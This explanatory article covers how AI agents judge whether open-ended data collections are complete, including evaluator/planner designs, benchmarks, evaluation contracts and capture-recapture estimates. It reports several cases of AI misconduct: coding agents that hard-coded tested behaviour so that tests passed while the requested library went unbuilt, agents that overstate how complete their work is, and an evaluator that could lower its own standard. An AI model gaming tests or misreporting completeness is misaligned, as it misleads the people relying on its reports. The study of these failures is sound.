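# Judging when an open-ended data collection is complete with separate evaluator and planner agents

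## What it takes to finish a collection whose size is unknown

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a job and carries it out with tools such as a search engine, a web browser and a code runner. People now use agents for a good deal of data collection. If the size of a collection is known in advance, as with the closing prices of 500 named shares, counting the results shows when the work is finished. But someone who wants every product a company ever sold, or every notice a government office ever published, can rarely say how many there are, and so has no total to count towards. One proposed method gives such jobs to two agents. The first collects the data. The second works out what a complete collection would contain, without seeing how the first goes about its work, and decides when to stop.

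### A worked case

Suppose an agent has to collect every announcement in a ministry's online archive. It opens the news page, sees ten announcements and a "next" link, and writes a script that follows the link to the end. The script collects 420 rows from 42 pages with no failed requests, so the agent reports that it has the complete archive. But the news page lists only recent years. Older announcements are under a separate index, and a few hundred exist only as scans on the old website of a ministry that has since merged into this one. The agent never looked in either place, and its logs don't show the gap because the script reached the end of the news list without errors.

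Xie (2026), in *Forage V2*, calls this kind of job an open-world task, which has no completion boundary at the start, so the agent has to discover one during the work. Benchmarks, unit tests and competitions are closed-world because somebody has already defined a full answer. An open-world task begins without a known number of items or a standard that a record must meet to count as one.

The ministry example needs five terms. The numerator is the number of valid, distinct target items collected so far. Of the 420 rows, 15 repeat a notice that the site pins to the top of several pages and 5 are job adverts, which leaves 400. The denominator is the estimated number of target items that exist under the current definition. The agent has seen no others, so it estimates 400. Coverage is the numerator divided by the denominator, here 100%. Recall is the numerator divided by the true number of target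 items. If the ministry published 1,600 announcements, recall is 400 / 1,600, or 25%. Precision is the share of collected rows that are valid and distinct, here 400 / 420, or about 95%.

Write n for the numerator, D for the estimated denominator and N for the true total. Then

coverage = n / D, recall = n / N, and so coverage = recall × (N / D).

An estimate four times too small makes coverage four times too high. If a second look turns up the older index but misses the scans, D might rise to 1,250 and coverage fall to 32%, which is closer to the real recall but still too high. An estimate can also be too large. With D at 2,000, coverage drops to 20%, below the real recall, and the agent may keep searching for announcements that were never published. Coverage equals recall only when D equals N, and N is unknown.

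### Who declares it finished

A person can write the completion criteria before the agent starts. This works when the person already knows the size of the answer, and if the ministry's registry can supply an official count, there is little reason to build anything more complex. It works badly when the person knows no more about the archive than the agent does. Xie observes that in practice users then become the evaluators by default. They read the output, notice a missing source, send the agent back, and decide when the result is good enough. This takes a person's attention on every job and catches only the gaps that person happens to notice.

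The agent can also judge for itself whether the collection is complete, which takes almost no extra work. But it has to estimate how much exists from the same evidence it used to collect. Xie cites an observation by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, that agents "confidently praise mediocre work" when they grade themselves, and treats this as the same problem. The two problems are related, but overrating the quality of one's work is a different mistake from underestimating how much one has missed, although an agent can easily make both.

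Xie chooses a separate evaluator that receives no criteria and has to discover them. It inspects the sources itself (a site's machine-readable list of its own pages, an interface that returns counts, an archival index) and uses them to define what belongs in the collection and estimate how many items there are. But the evaluator is another language model with no independent access to the true total, so if both agents overlook the merged ministry's old website, they will agree on a wrong answer. The design still makes estimating the archive's size a separate task, which the lone agent never attempted.

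Xie's design, Forage, has two AI agents and one ordinary program. The Evaluator defines completeness and measures progress, the Planner works out how to collect the data, and the Executor runs the scripts that the two agents write. Neither agent can see the other's code, context or working files, a rule Xie calls method isolation. They exchange information only through shared artifacts, which are files both can read. A round is one pass through all three parts, and a run is the full series of rounds. The software around the agents, called the harness, starts them, sets their budgets and controls which files each can access.

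| Part | What it is | What it does in a round | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | AI agent | Estimates the denominator, audits the latest results, decides whether to continue | A measuring script, the evaluation contract (its public statement of what counts as an item and what form records must have) and a gap report on what is missing |
| Planner | AI agent | Reads the metrics and the gap report, chooses a collection strategy | A collecting script |
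| Executor | Ordinary program with no language model | Runs the collecting script, then the measuring script | New records and updated metrics |
| Shared artifacts | Files open to both agents | Give each agent the other's published results without the methods behind them | The dataset, the metrics and the evaluation contract |

The evidence for this design is thin. Huaqing Xie, an independent researcher, has published two reports on it, V1 and then V2 in April 2026. V1 covered two collections, a government announcement archive and a historical publication. V2 added two more, the specifications of NVIDIA's desktop graphics cards and the proteins that UniProt, a public protein database, associates with type 2 diabetes. It also included research-level mathematics questions, where the "denominator" is the number of checks the Evaluator estimates a solution needs. V2 has 24 collection runs, 18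 on graphics cards and six on proteins, all with Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

V2 also cannot show what a separate Evaluator adds, because every condition includes one. For that evidence, Xie relies on V1, where a lone agent reached 15.9% recall and an Evaluator and Planner together reached 98.8%. Nobody knows the true number of NVIDIA cards, so V2's percentages for that task measure coverage against each run's own estimate. The Forage project page reports one of these, 98.6% coverage, which a reader could mistake for the same measure as V1's 98.8% recall.

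### How much agents leave out

The evidence that agents return incomplete collections is stronger than the evidence for Xie's remedy. *WideSearch* (Wong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark of 200 collection tasks, half in English and half in Chinese, built at ByteDance from real user queries. One task is to list every concert on Taylor Swift's tours from January 2010 to May 2025, with date, tour name, country, city and venue. The reference table has 533 rows. The tasks are more tedious than difficult. People who worked through a sample of them needed 2.33 hours and 44 web pages on average.

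Wong and colleagues score an agent's table at three levels. The success rate is the share of tables that match the reference exactly. Row F1 compares whole rows, and item F1 compares single cells. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR / (P + R), so it is high only when both P and R are high. The ministry agent, with 95% precision and 25% recall, would get an F1 of about 40%.

These levels are easy to mix up, and Xie does so in V2, which cites WideSearch as evidence that agents achieve "only 5.1% actual coverage" while reporting high confidence. The 5.1% is the success rate of the best system, a team of agents running OpenAI's o3 model, and means that about one table in twenty had no mistakes. The same system's item F1 was 57.3%. In the later version of *WideSearch* by Wong, Wang and colleagues (2026), published at the machine-learning conference ICLR, the best success rate is 7%, again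 counting only perfect tables. None of the three scores measures how confident an agent was.

An agent can get nearly every cell right and still rarely produce a perfect table. The English tasks average roughly 1,000 cells per table. If errors were independent, an agent with 99.7% accuracy per cell would produce a perfect table of that size only about 5% of the time (0.997 to the power of 1,000). Real errors cluster, which is why o3 could reach a 5.1% success rate with much lower cell accuracy. The share of items found therefore can't be calculated from the success rate.

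Retries widen the gap between the two measures. Wong and colleagues ran one model, Kimi K2, up to 128 times on each task and kept the best attempt. Item F1 approached 80%, while the share of tasks with even one perfect table stayed below 20%. They conclude that finding a single fact is not the hard part. However, picking the best of 128 attempts required the reference table. Anyone collecting a real archive without one would still have to judge which attempt was the most complete.

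Recall, the part of F1 that measures completeness, was well below precision on every subset of the benchmark, so the agents left out more than they got wrong. Wong and colleagues read the agents' reasoning and found that some agents never broke the question into enough separate searches, while others gave up after one failed search and answered with what they had.

Newer systems have narrowed this gap. *SearchOS-V1* (July 2026) compares a team of cooperating search agents with a single agent that alternates between reasoning and searching. On WideSearch, the single agent has an item precision of 82.9% and a recall of 70.2%. The team reaches 83.9% precision and 79.7% recall, so nearly all of the gain comes from finding items that the single agent missed.

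Cell-level scores have risen a long way since 2025, but the share of perfect tables has risen less. OpenRouter's *WideSearch* (2026), a leaderboard from a company that gives developers access to many models, ranked GPT-5.6 Sol first as of August 11, with a cell-level score (item F1) of 84.0% and 21 of 100 tables complete. The cheaper GPT-5.6 Luna reached 83.4% and 22 tables. Raising the limit from one search turn to 25 increased GPT-5.6 Sol's complete tables from 13% to 21% with one search engine, though with another they fell by a point between five turns and 25. The models read only the excerpts that a search engine returns, never full pages, so they score lower than a full agent would. In one sample run, the task was to list the clinics of a certain kind near Fresno, California. With a single search turn, the model listed three of the six in a tidy table that still scored 62.2% at the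 cell level.

The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (2026), from a team at Shanghai AI Laboratory and several Chinese universities, has the newest scores, from November. It compares six models on WideSearch. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash-1017 leads with 86.3, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 84.0 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 83.3. These scores are almost certainly item F1 rather than the share of tables completed, since GPT-5.6 Sol completed only about a fifth of the tables in OpenRouter's run. Claude Opus 5 scored no higher than 68.2% with OpenRouter, so the tools around a model can matter as much as the choice of model. The report also reproduces published results for GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but none on WideSearch, so the strongest models may well score above 86.3.

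Wong and colleagues had ten people each work alone on two tasks, with any tools and as much time as they liked. They got 20% of the tables perfect and scored 82.4% on item F1. Current models score roughly the same, but on a different set of questions. Wong and colleagues also report that several people who check each other's work can get close to 100%, which gives some support for adding a second, independent check.

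*Ko-WideSearch* (Jeong, 2026), a Korean benchmark related to WideSearch, tested twenty systems on 228 tables, such as the elected head of every metropolitan province in two local elections, with party, turnout, age and vote share. Its "Item-F1" measures whether the agent found the right rows, whereas WideSearch's counts cells, so the scores are not comparable. GPT-5.5 scored 92.8% on finding the rows and 53.7% on rows with every cell correct, and got 19.3% of whole tables right. Jeong reran three of the systems with more detailed scoring and found that precision and recall on the rows were balanced, at 85 and 86 for GPT-5.5. Those agents got cells wrong, but they did not systematically omit or invent members.

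Searching more did not give the weak systems good scores either. Qwen3.6 made 66 tool calls per table, the most of any system, compared with 33 for GPT-5.5, but it had nearly the lowest row score.

The difference is most likely because Jeong's questions name closed sets. A question about 17 provinces and two elections needs 34 rows, and an agent can work that out before it opens a page. It can't work out the size of a ministry's archive this way. Jeong also had to solve the completeness problem to build the benchmark, and did so with a second agent that listed the members from the question alone. Jeong included a table only if the two lists agreed closely enough.

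### Denominator blindness

Xie calls what happened at the ministry "denominator blindness". An agent tends to underestimate how much exists, so it reports high coverage when it has found only a fraction. Its count of what it found may be accurate, but it never tried to discover the total. Xie argues that this happens because one agent both does the work and grades it, not because of poor prompting or a weak model. The Forage project page goes further and says that larger models, better prompts and richer tools don't remove the conflict between those two roles.

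That claim is stronger than the evidence supports. V2 has no lone agent to compare, let alone one with a better prompt. The direct evidence is V1's lone agent, which reported 100%, and it covers only two collections. The recall gaps in WideSearch and SearchOS are consistent with the claim, but they show only that agents omit items. Graders compared tables with a reference, so an agent that returned 70% of the items would score the same whether it reported 70% or claimed to have everything.

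V2's records suggest that the Evaluator tends to underestimate the collection's size at first, though not always. In five of the six graphics-card runs with Claude Opus, its first estimate was 5 to 11% below its final one. In the remaining run, the estimate started at 295, fell to 262 and settled on 274. On the protein task, where the database answers structured queries, five of the six runs ended on 28 and the other on 30, so the Evaluator was unlikely to miss many items.

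The clearest exception is Claude Sonnet, the weaker model, when it worked without lessons from earlier runs. It estimated that there were 320 to 411 NVIDIA cards, while Opus's final estimates were between 265 and 303. If Opus was roughly right, Sonnet's estimates were too high, which made its reported coverage of 90.7 to 96.5% too low. A separate Evaluator produced these estimates, so they do not refute Xie's claim about agents that grade themselves, but they do rule out lowering every coverage figure as a simple fix. Xie attributes the excess to imprecise deduplication, which means that Sonnet erred in deciding what counted as one product, however widely it had searched.

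## Define an item and write the evaluation contract

That kind of error is easy to make in the graphics-card task, which covers every desktop graphics card product that NVIDIA released from 1990 to 2024 but doesn't define "product". Shops have sold the same model with different types of memory (DDR3 or the faster GDDR5) and for different motherboard slots (AGP or the newer PCIe). Some of the cards that PC makers buy are existing models under new names, called OEM rebadges. Xie leaves open whether each of these counts as a separate product, and reports that the answer varied between runs, even with the same AI model.

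An agent has to settle it before counting anything, because the answer changes both the numerator and the denominator.

### Four records, four totals

Take four records of an invented card.

| Record | Name | Chip | Slot | Memory | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Aurora 200 | A1 | PCIe | 1 GB GDDR5 | Public |
| 2 | Aurora 200 | A1 | PCIe | 1 GB DDR3 | Public |
| 3 | Aurora 200 | A1 | AGP | 1 GB DDR3 | Public |
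| 4 | Aurora 205 | A1 | PCIe | 1 GB GDDR5 | PC makers (same card as record 1) |

Someone writing a history of NVIDIA's designs might merge every variant and rebadge and count one product, while someone who repairs old computers would count four, because they need to know the slot, the memory and the name on the label. In Xie's example, the Evaluator developed a rule over several runs to merge rebadges with identical specifications but keep different types of graphics memory separate. If that rule extends to DDR3, the table holds two products, or three if the slot matters too.

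Suppose the Planner has found records 1 and 2. Under the historian's definition, the Planner has one product out of one, or 100% coverage. Under the repairer's definition, it has two out of four, or 50%. If the Planner counts like the repairer and the Evaluator counts like the historian, the calculated coverage is 200%.

Xie concludes that no single true number of NVIDIA cards exists, and adds on the Forage project page that reasonable observers can disagree about what a desktop card is. That is right for the task as worded, but once somebody fixes a definition, there is a true number, even if nobody can find it. Xie also attributes the spread in Opus's final estimates to ambiguity in the definition. A run that overlooked some cards would add to the same spread, and readers could tell the two causes apart only if each run wrote down its definition.

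The easiest solution is to borrow an existing definition of an item. The protein task could do this because UniProt already marks which entries its curators have reviewed and which diseases each entry relates to. If the ministry gives each announcement a reference number, those numbers can largely define what counts as one item.

### What goes into the contract

In V2 the two agents share the definition through eval_contract.md, a file that the Evaluator writes to the shared workspace each round. It covers the output format, the meaning of each field and the qualities that the Evaluator will measure. Xie compares it to an auditor's terms of engagement. V2 doesn't list required clauses, but problems in its runs suggest most of those below.

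Inclusion and exclusion rules state which types of borderline case count. The word "desktop" should exclude laptop chips and Quadro cards, which NVIDIA sells for professional workstations. In one V2 run, a script that read Wikipedia's tables added 25 such products, which the Planner had to remove in the next round.

The identity rule determines when two records describe the same item. In the Korean benchmark, Jeong uses a membership key, the one or two columns that identify a row. A table of nine budget airlines uses the airline's name as its key, while parent company, launch year, hub and fleet size are attributes. A table of teams by season needs both columns. The repairer's list of cards would need three: name, slot and memory type. Jeong separates stable columns from those whose values vary between sources, and a good key uses stable columns. Clock speed would make a poor key because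 two websites that round it differently would turn one card into two. Jeong also uses the same comparison rule to build the reference tables and to grade the answers. Forage needs a common rule too, because the Planner removes duplicates and the Evaluator counts the remaining items.

Required fields are the ones a record must have to count. V2's main text requires nine fields for each graphics card, from product name to memory frequency, but the specification given to the agents requires only the product name, chip name and release date. A card with an unknown memory frequency would therefore count under the specification but not under the main text.

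The contract should also state which sources can support a record and which one prevails when they disagree. A list that is too narrow can make the job impossible. TechPowerUp, the most comprehensive database of graphics cards, blocked the agents' automated requests, so a contract that accepted only TechPowerUp would have left them with no usable source. The list should also allow new sources to be added, or the Planner has little reason to look for them.

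A cut-off date matters most when the collection is still growing. The ministry publishes new announcements every week, so without a cut-off the total rises while the agents work. All of V2's tasks were static, and the graphics-card task included an end date. Its contract would still need a rule for whether a card announced in December 2024 and sold from January 2025 counts as a 2024 release.

Quality checks catch records that have the right format but the wrong contents. In one of Sonnet's runs, the measuring script reported 89% coverage in the third round. The Evaluator then checked the records and found that 88.1% of them had a date where the product name should be, because the columns had shifted. It put the true coverage at 33.9%. A rule that a product name can't be a date would have caught the problem immediately.

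The last clause covers fields with no value. A blank can mean that the Planner failed to fetch the value, or that no source has it. In one protein run, six proteins had no entry for biological pathways and one had no disease-associated variants. The Evaluator checked the live database and confirmed that the information didn't exist. If it had reported those blanks as gaps, the Planner would have spent the next round looking for data that nobody has published. The Evaluator recorded a lesson to check a sample of blanks against the source before reporting them.

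The Planner can also use a label for absent data as an excuse to stop looking, so the contract should require evidence that the data is absent. *DRAFT-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of professional design work, similarly lets an assessor leave out a requirement only with an explicit reason why it doesn't apply.

### A contract for the ministry archive

| Clause | Version 1, 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Item | A dated public notice issued by the ministry, or by a ministry that has since merged into it. |
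| Include | Press notices, consultations, and corrections that have their own reference number. |
| Exclude | Job adverts, event calendars, and pages that only link to a notice. |
| Same item | Two records with the same issuing body and reference number. Without a number: the same body, date and title, ignoring capitals and punctuation. A scan and a web page of one notice are one item. |
| Required fields | Title, issuing body, date, source address. |
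| Optional fields | Reference number, topic, full text. |
| Sources | Any official website or public archive that shows the notice itself. Search-engine excerpts can help to find a notice but can't support a record. If sources disagree, the earliest official copy prevails. |
| Cut-off | Notices dated 30 June 2026 or earlier. |
| Quality | Every date is a real date before the cut-off. No title is a date. The source address opens a page or scan that shows the title. |
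| No value | "Absent": the collector checked the notice and found no value (list the pages checked). "Failed": a page didn't load or the script couldn't read it. "Unchecked": nobody has looked. Never guess. |
| Changes | Each new version has a number, a reason and coverage under both the old and the new rules. |

"Absent" is an acceptable value for an optional field, but "failed" still counts as a gap. A notice with no date anywhere would fail the required-fields clause, so the Evaluator would have to list it separately or amend the contract.

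The first clause has the largest effect. Excluding the scans from the merged ministry would raise the lone agent's recall from 25% to 32%. Both readings of "the ministry's archive" are reasonable. The Evaluator can discover that the old website exists, but it can't learn by searching which reading the user wants, so it should ask. *Software Engineering in the Agent Era* (2026) describes a process that fits this case, in which a request in ordinary language is clarified, turned into a structured specification, and then turned into constraints that a program can check. In Forage, the contract is the structured specification and the measuring script contains the checks.

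### How much the contract should give away

A vague contract leaves the Planner to guess. According to *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, too little specification usually leads to divergent attempts, more time spent on clarification, and rework. The V2 results are consistent with this. When Sonnet's Evaluator had Opus's lessons, it could write a more precise contract from the first round, and those runs finished sooner. But the Planner had the lessons too, so V2 doesn't establish how much the contract itself contributed.

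If the contract is precise, the Planner may learn what the Evaluator will check and do only that. *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) found this in an experiment with two coding agents, one running Claude Opus 4.7 and the other GPT-5.5. The agents had to rebuild an interactive data table as a reusable software library. A suite of 222 tests checked its behaviour through a small demonstration app. In six runs without access to the tests, the agents delivered real but unfinished libraries that passed between 148 and 189 of them.

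In the other 12 runs, the agent had access to the tests. In eleven of them, the agent used the tests and its code passed 221 or 222. But in seven of those eleven, the agent had written some of the tested behaviour directly into the demonstration app and left that part of the library unused or missing. One GPT-5.5 run produced a single file of 1,758 lines and no library. In the twelfth run, the agent never ran the tests, and its code passed 161.

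The instructions in every run included a request for reusable parts, so a clearer request would probably not have been enough. Half of the 12 runs also had a prompt that described the tests as "a development aid, not as the goal". Claude built a working library in all three of its runs with that prompt and in one of three without it. GPT-5.5 bypassed the library in all five runs where it used the tests, regardless of the prompt.

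Hiding the measuring script doesn't solve this either. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, the agents saw only the name of each test and whether it passed, never its code. Forage's Planner gets comparable feedback from the metrics and the gap report. It is more useful to measure every requirement that matters. If the Evaluator checks only that each record has a title and a date, the Planner can copy both from an index page and never open the announcement, so the specimen contract also checks the source address. The experiment covers 18 runs on one programming task, so we don't know how often a data-collecting agent would behave this way.

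Xie compares method isolation to an audit in which "the party being evaluated cannot see the evaluation criteria", but also describes the contract as a public statement of format and quality. Both descriptions can be true only if the criteria are public and the tests are private. *Relic* (2026), a paper on organisations of AI agents, makes this distinction. If a specification asks a program to handle all valid JSON files, a hidden test can use a JSON file the agent has never seen. If it asks for JSON and CSV, a hidden test that requires YAML adds an unpublished requirement.

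For the ministry, the contract should state that every title must match its source, but the Evaluator can withhold which 30 records it will open and which old notices it will look for in the dataset. It can't fairly reject scans if the contract allows them.

Two other projects also keep some checks private. *OCTAVE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents build browser games, gives each task six public requirements and four hidden ones that must follow from the public description. Its rules for public requirements exclude subjective adjectives and unsupported thresholds, and they would also suit a collection contract. *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026), a method for building agents from tests, shows the agent-building program 40 to 70% of the tests and hides the rest. In production, it reveals a hidden test once the agent has failed it. Similarly, when the Evaluator names a missing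 notice in a gap report, that notice is no longer private, so the Evaluator needs a new one for its private list.

The Evaluator can also break its own contract by accident. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) checks for this by running the tests on a different solution that also satisfies the contract. The Evaluator could similarly run its measuring script on a dozen correct records in an unusual but permitted form, say with the columns in another order. If the script rejects them, it enforces a rule that isn't in the contract.

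### Contracts agreed before the work

Benchmarks usually settle all this in advance. Wong and colleagues, for example, supply a fixed set of columns with each question.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OmniStepBench*, put such an agreement into mathematical form. Their benchmark has 233 tasks, and each comes with an artifact contract that lists the files an agent must deliver and a pass-or-fail test for each file. Write a₁ to aₖ for the required file locations and φ₁ to φₖ for the tests. Each φ reads a file and returns 1 if it is valid and 0 if not. Then

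satisfaction = [a₁ exists] × φ₁(a₁) × … × [aₖ exists] × φₖ(aₖ),

where a bracket equals 1 if the file exists and 0 if it doesn't. A single missing or invalid file makes the whole product 0.

Checking format rules with a script catches failures that an AI judge can overlook. In one task, a model had to write its answer to a file called answer.txt. It put the correct answer inside text that looked like a command to write the file, but never created the file. The AI judge still gave it full marks. Liu and colleagues found 143 scores that the evidence didn't support, though the causes varied. Format rules therefore belong in the measuring script, where the Evaluator's impressions can't override them.

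But such an artifact contract can't show whether a collection is complete. Each test checks only the delivered file, so a valid table passes whether it has 400 announcements or 1,600. Liu and colleagues use a separate scorer for completeness and correctness, and they dropped any task for which they couldn't define a reliable one. They would probably have dropped the ministry archive for that reason.

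In Anthropic's harness for building applications, the agents write the contract themselves. Unlike Forage's planner, its planner expands a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. A generator then builds the product in stages called sprints, and an evaluator tests it. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two exchange files until they agree on a "sprint contract". The generator writes code only after they agree. In one project, the planner expanded a one-sentence request for a video-game maker into 16 features over ten sprints, and the contract for the third sprint had 27 criteria for the level editor alone.

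Xie groups this harness with systems whose standards exist before the work begins, and describes those standards as written by a human. Xie is right about the timing, but agents wrote the sprint contracts. Xie's quotation about agents that "confidently praise mediocre work" is also inexact. Anthropic wrote that they "tend to respond by confidently praising the work", even when a person would find it obviously mediocre. The meaning is close enough that the difference doesn't affect Xie's argument.

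The larger difference is that Anthropic's generator helps choose the tests it will face, while Forage's Planner has no say in its contract. Negotiation can expose an impractical requirement early, but it also lets the generator propose easy tests. Anthropic doesn't compare negotiated contracts with imposed ones. When Claude Opus 4.6 came out, Anthropic dropped the sprints but kept the evaluator, which then checked the finished application.

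Anthropic also found that the wording of criteria affects the work as well as the grade. In a related web design experiment, where both agents saw the criteria, the phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the designs look more alike. Even the first drafts were better than those made without criteria. Examples in a collection contract may have a similar effect. If they all come from the ministry's current website, the Planner may be slower to look elsewhere.

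### Changing the contract during a run

A contract for an open-world task can't stay fixed, because the agents will meet cases that nobody foresaw. Suppose the Planner finds that the old ministry issued a numbered correction for every misprint. The Evaluator decides that these shouldn't count as separate announcements, and writes version 2 of the contract with a rule that merges each correction with its original.

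At that point the Planner has collected 1,200 of an estimated 1,600 items, including 50 of an estimated 200 corrections. In the next round it finds 70 more original announcements.

| | Version 1 (corrections count) | Version 2 (corrections merged) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the new round | 1,200 / 1,600 = 75.0% | 1,150 / 1,400 = 82.1% |
| After the new round | 1,270 / 1,600 = 79.4% | 1,220 / 1,400 = 87.1% |

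Reporting that coverage rose from 75% to 87% would be misleading, because about seven of those twelve points come from the new definition. Scoring the old data under both versions of the definition separates the effect of the new definition from the effect of new data. This requires keeping merged and excluded records in the dataset, with a label, because nobody can recalculate coverage under version 1 after the Planner has deleted the corrections.

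The files also have to show which version is in force. Otherwise, as *Intermediate Artifacts as First-Class Citizens* (2026) describes, two sets of criteria stay active and whoever uses them next has to guess which one applies. A change to the contract affects other files too. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* lists what its makers must update after a substantive revision, including the contract, the tests, the reference solution and the review. In Forage, the equivalent list would be the contract, the measuring script, the denominator estimate and the gap report.

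*Agentic Artifact Creation* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 259 systems and benchmarks, makes the general case for versions. It argues that open-ended work has criteria, but they are incomplete and change as people see results. A fixed reference answer can penalise a legitimate alternative, and a single score can hide which criterion failed. The survey proposes a "versioned acceptance specification" that records the fixed constraints, the preferences that may still change, the supporting evidence and the role of each evaluator. For the ministry, the cut-off date would be a fixed constraint. The treatment of corrections would be a preference that may change, and the old ministry's numbered misprints would be the evidence for changing it.

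Wang and colleagues also treat an approval as valid only for the version it was based on. When a requirement or a source changes, the evaluator should withdraw the approvals that depended on it and recheck the affected parts. After the change to corrections, for example, the Evaluator would have to recount the duplicates but not reopen every source address. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark called Mr. Dre, in which agents revising their work showed regressions of 16 to 27% in content they had already covered or in their citations. But they describe the evidence on rechecking after changes as sparse and their own proposals as hypotheses, and their survey doesn't test a versioned specification against an unversioned one.

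V2 lets the Evaluator revise the contract between rounds. Xie likens this to renegotiation, although the Planner takes no part in it. The Evaluator also decides when to stop, so it could reach its target by narrowing the definition. Wang and colleagues recommend independent authorisation for changes to protected criteria, so that a system can't pass by lowering its own standard. In the ministry's case, the user could authorise changes based on the stated reason and the two coverage figures, without inspecting the records every round.

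## Estimate how many items exist

Once the contract defines an item, the Evaluator can estimate how many exist. It should start with external anchors, which are evidence of the total from outside the Planner's results. Xie requires them for every data collection and names three kinds: sitemaps, API counts and archival indices. Official registers are a fourth. None of these sources counts items exactly as the contract defines them, so the Evaluator should check each one before relying on it.

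### Counts that already exist

| Anchor | What it counts | How it misleads | How to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitemap (a website's list of its own pages for search engines) | Page addresses | It often leaves out old websites and scans. A notice in two languages has two addresses. | Open 50 random addresses and count the notices. Look for ten old notices that you know exist. |
| API total | Records that match a query | The query may have a default filter, such as current notices only. Some systems stop counting at a limit such as 10,000. | Query each year separately and add up the results. |
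| Archive index | Boxes, volumes or saved pages | One box may hold 200 notices. A web archive may hold 30 copies of one page. | Count the notices in a few entries of each kind. |
| Official register | Whatever the office had to register | Withdrawn notices leave gaps in the numbering. Older notices may have no number. | Look up some collected notices in the register, and some register entries on the website. |

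Suppose the ministry's sitemap has 2,000 addresses. The Evaluator opens 50 at random and 30 of them are notices, which suggests about 1,200 notices on the current website, with a 95% range of roughly 930 to 1,470. This estimate excludes the merged ministry's old website, which isn't in the sitemap.

If the ministry numbers its notices in one unbroken series, the last number gives the total. But this depends on every notice having a number. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, Theodoro (2026) tested a similar count on logs of AI agents' actions after deleting some entries at random. When one component numbered every action, a 95% interval based on the numbers contained the true count in 94.4% of trials. When 5% of the actions bypassed that component and so had no number, the interval contained the true count in only 0.2% of trials. The same error could occur if the ministry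 had absorbed another one whose notices were numbered separately or not at all.

Two anchors that agree may also come from the same source. If the ministry generates its sitemap and its API from one database, a notice missing from that database is missing from both counts.

In the graphics-card task, the block on TechPowerUp also kept the agents from using a promising reference point for their estimates. The site's database has about 3,300 entries, more than ten times Opus's final estimates, but the agents couldn't check which ones met their definition. One agent recorded that Wikipedia covers about 95% of the consumer desktop cards on TechPowerUp. Xie doesn't explain how an agent that couldn't open the database arrived at that figure, which was passed on to later runs as a lesson.

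The protein task was much easier, because the Evaluator could query UniProt's API for the reviewed entries linked to type 2 diabetes and count them. Five of the six runs ended on 28 and the other on 30. Each run took three to five rounds and cost between $2.14 and $3.87. Later runs had access to the lessons from earlier ones, so the runs were not fully independent, but the first run had no lessons and also reached 28.

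That agreement shows that the agents could repeat a database query. Their instructions were to find "all proteins directly associated with human Type 2 Diabetes", without limiting the search to reviewed entries. Someone who used another database or accepted unreviewed entries could get a longer list. Xie doesn't identify the two extra proteins in the sixth run, so they could have come from a broader query or been entries that the other runs missed. The reported coverage for that run was 99.9%, which can't be a simple count, because missing one protein out of 30 would give 96.7%. The measuring script must have included something else in the score, perhaps how many fields were filled in.

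### Two searches and their overlap

Many collections have no such database, but the Evaluator can run its own search and compare the results with the Planner's. Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way. They catch some animals, mark and release them, and see what share of the next catch has marks. This is called capture-recapture, and its simplest formula is the Lincoln-Petersen estimate.

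Take a smaller archive, also invented. The Planner has collected 240 notices. The Evaluator's own search finds 100, and 80 of those are also in the Planner's dataset. The Evaluator's list serves as a sample of the archive. Since the Planner has 80% of the sample, it probably has about 80% of the archive, which would make the total 240 / 0.8 = 300. In general, if the two lists have n₁ and n₂ items and share m, then

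D = n₁ × n₂ / m = 240 × 100 / 80 = 300.

Together the agents have found 240 + 100 − 80 = 260 different notices, so the formula's estimate includes 40 that neither has found. The 260 is a direct count, so the total can't be lower if all of those notices are valid.

Lincoln-Petersen tends to be too high when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when the overlap is zero. Chapman's version corrects for this:

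D = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) / (m + 1) − 1.

The Chapman estimator gives 299.5 for this archive, so the correction hardly matters here. It makes a larger difference with lists of 12 and 8 items that share only 2, where Lincoln-Petersen gives 48 and Chapman gives 38.

The usual variance for Chapman's estimate is

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) / [(m + 1)²(m + 2)].

Here the variance is about 145, so the standard error, its square root, is 12. A 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate, from 276 to 323 items, which puts the Planner's coverage between 74% and 87%.

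These figures are valid only under several assumptions. The archive must not change between the two searches. Both lists must contain only valid items, and the agents must match the lists correctly. The searches must also be independent, so that a notice the Planner finds easily isn't one that the Evaluator also finds easily. Small violations can move the estimate a long way:

| What happens | Planner | Evaluator | Shared | Estimated total | Apparent coverage |
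|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 240 | 100 | 80 | 300 | 80% |
| 10 shared notices fail to match because their titles differ | 240 | 100 | 70 | 343 | 70% |
| 8 pairs of different notices match by mistake | 240 | 100 | 88 | 273 | 88% |
| 10 job adverts get into the Evaluator's list | 240 | 110 | 80 | 330 | 73% |
| Both agents use the same search engine and find mostly the same notices | 240 | 100 | 95 | 253 | 95% |
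| The Planner collects the 20 notices it lacked from the Evaluator's list | 260 | 100 | 100 | 260 | 100% |

Matching items is error-prone. *DeepSearchQA* (2026), a benchmark of questions with long lists as answers, found that search agents commonly fail to recognise two versions of an item as the same, which inflates their lists. Theodoro's experiments had the opposite problem, because a program that matched log entries by what an action did sometimes paired two different actions with the same effect. With this matching, the 95% interval in one of the two test environments contained the true count only 40% of the time, compared with 95% when every action had an exact identifier. The ministry's reference numbers could serve as such an identifier, which is another reason to put them in the contract.

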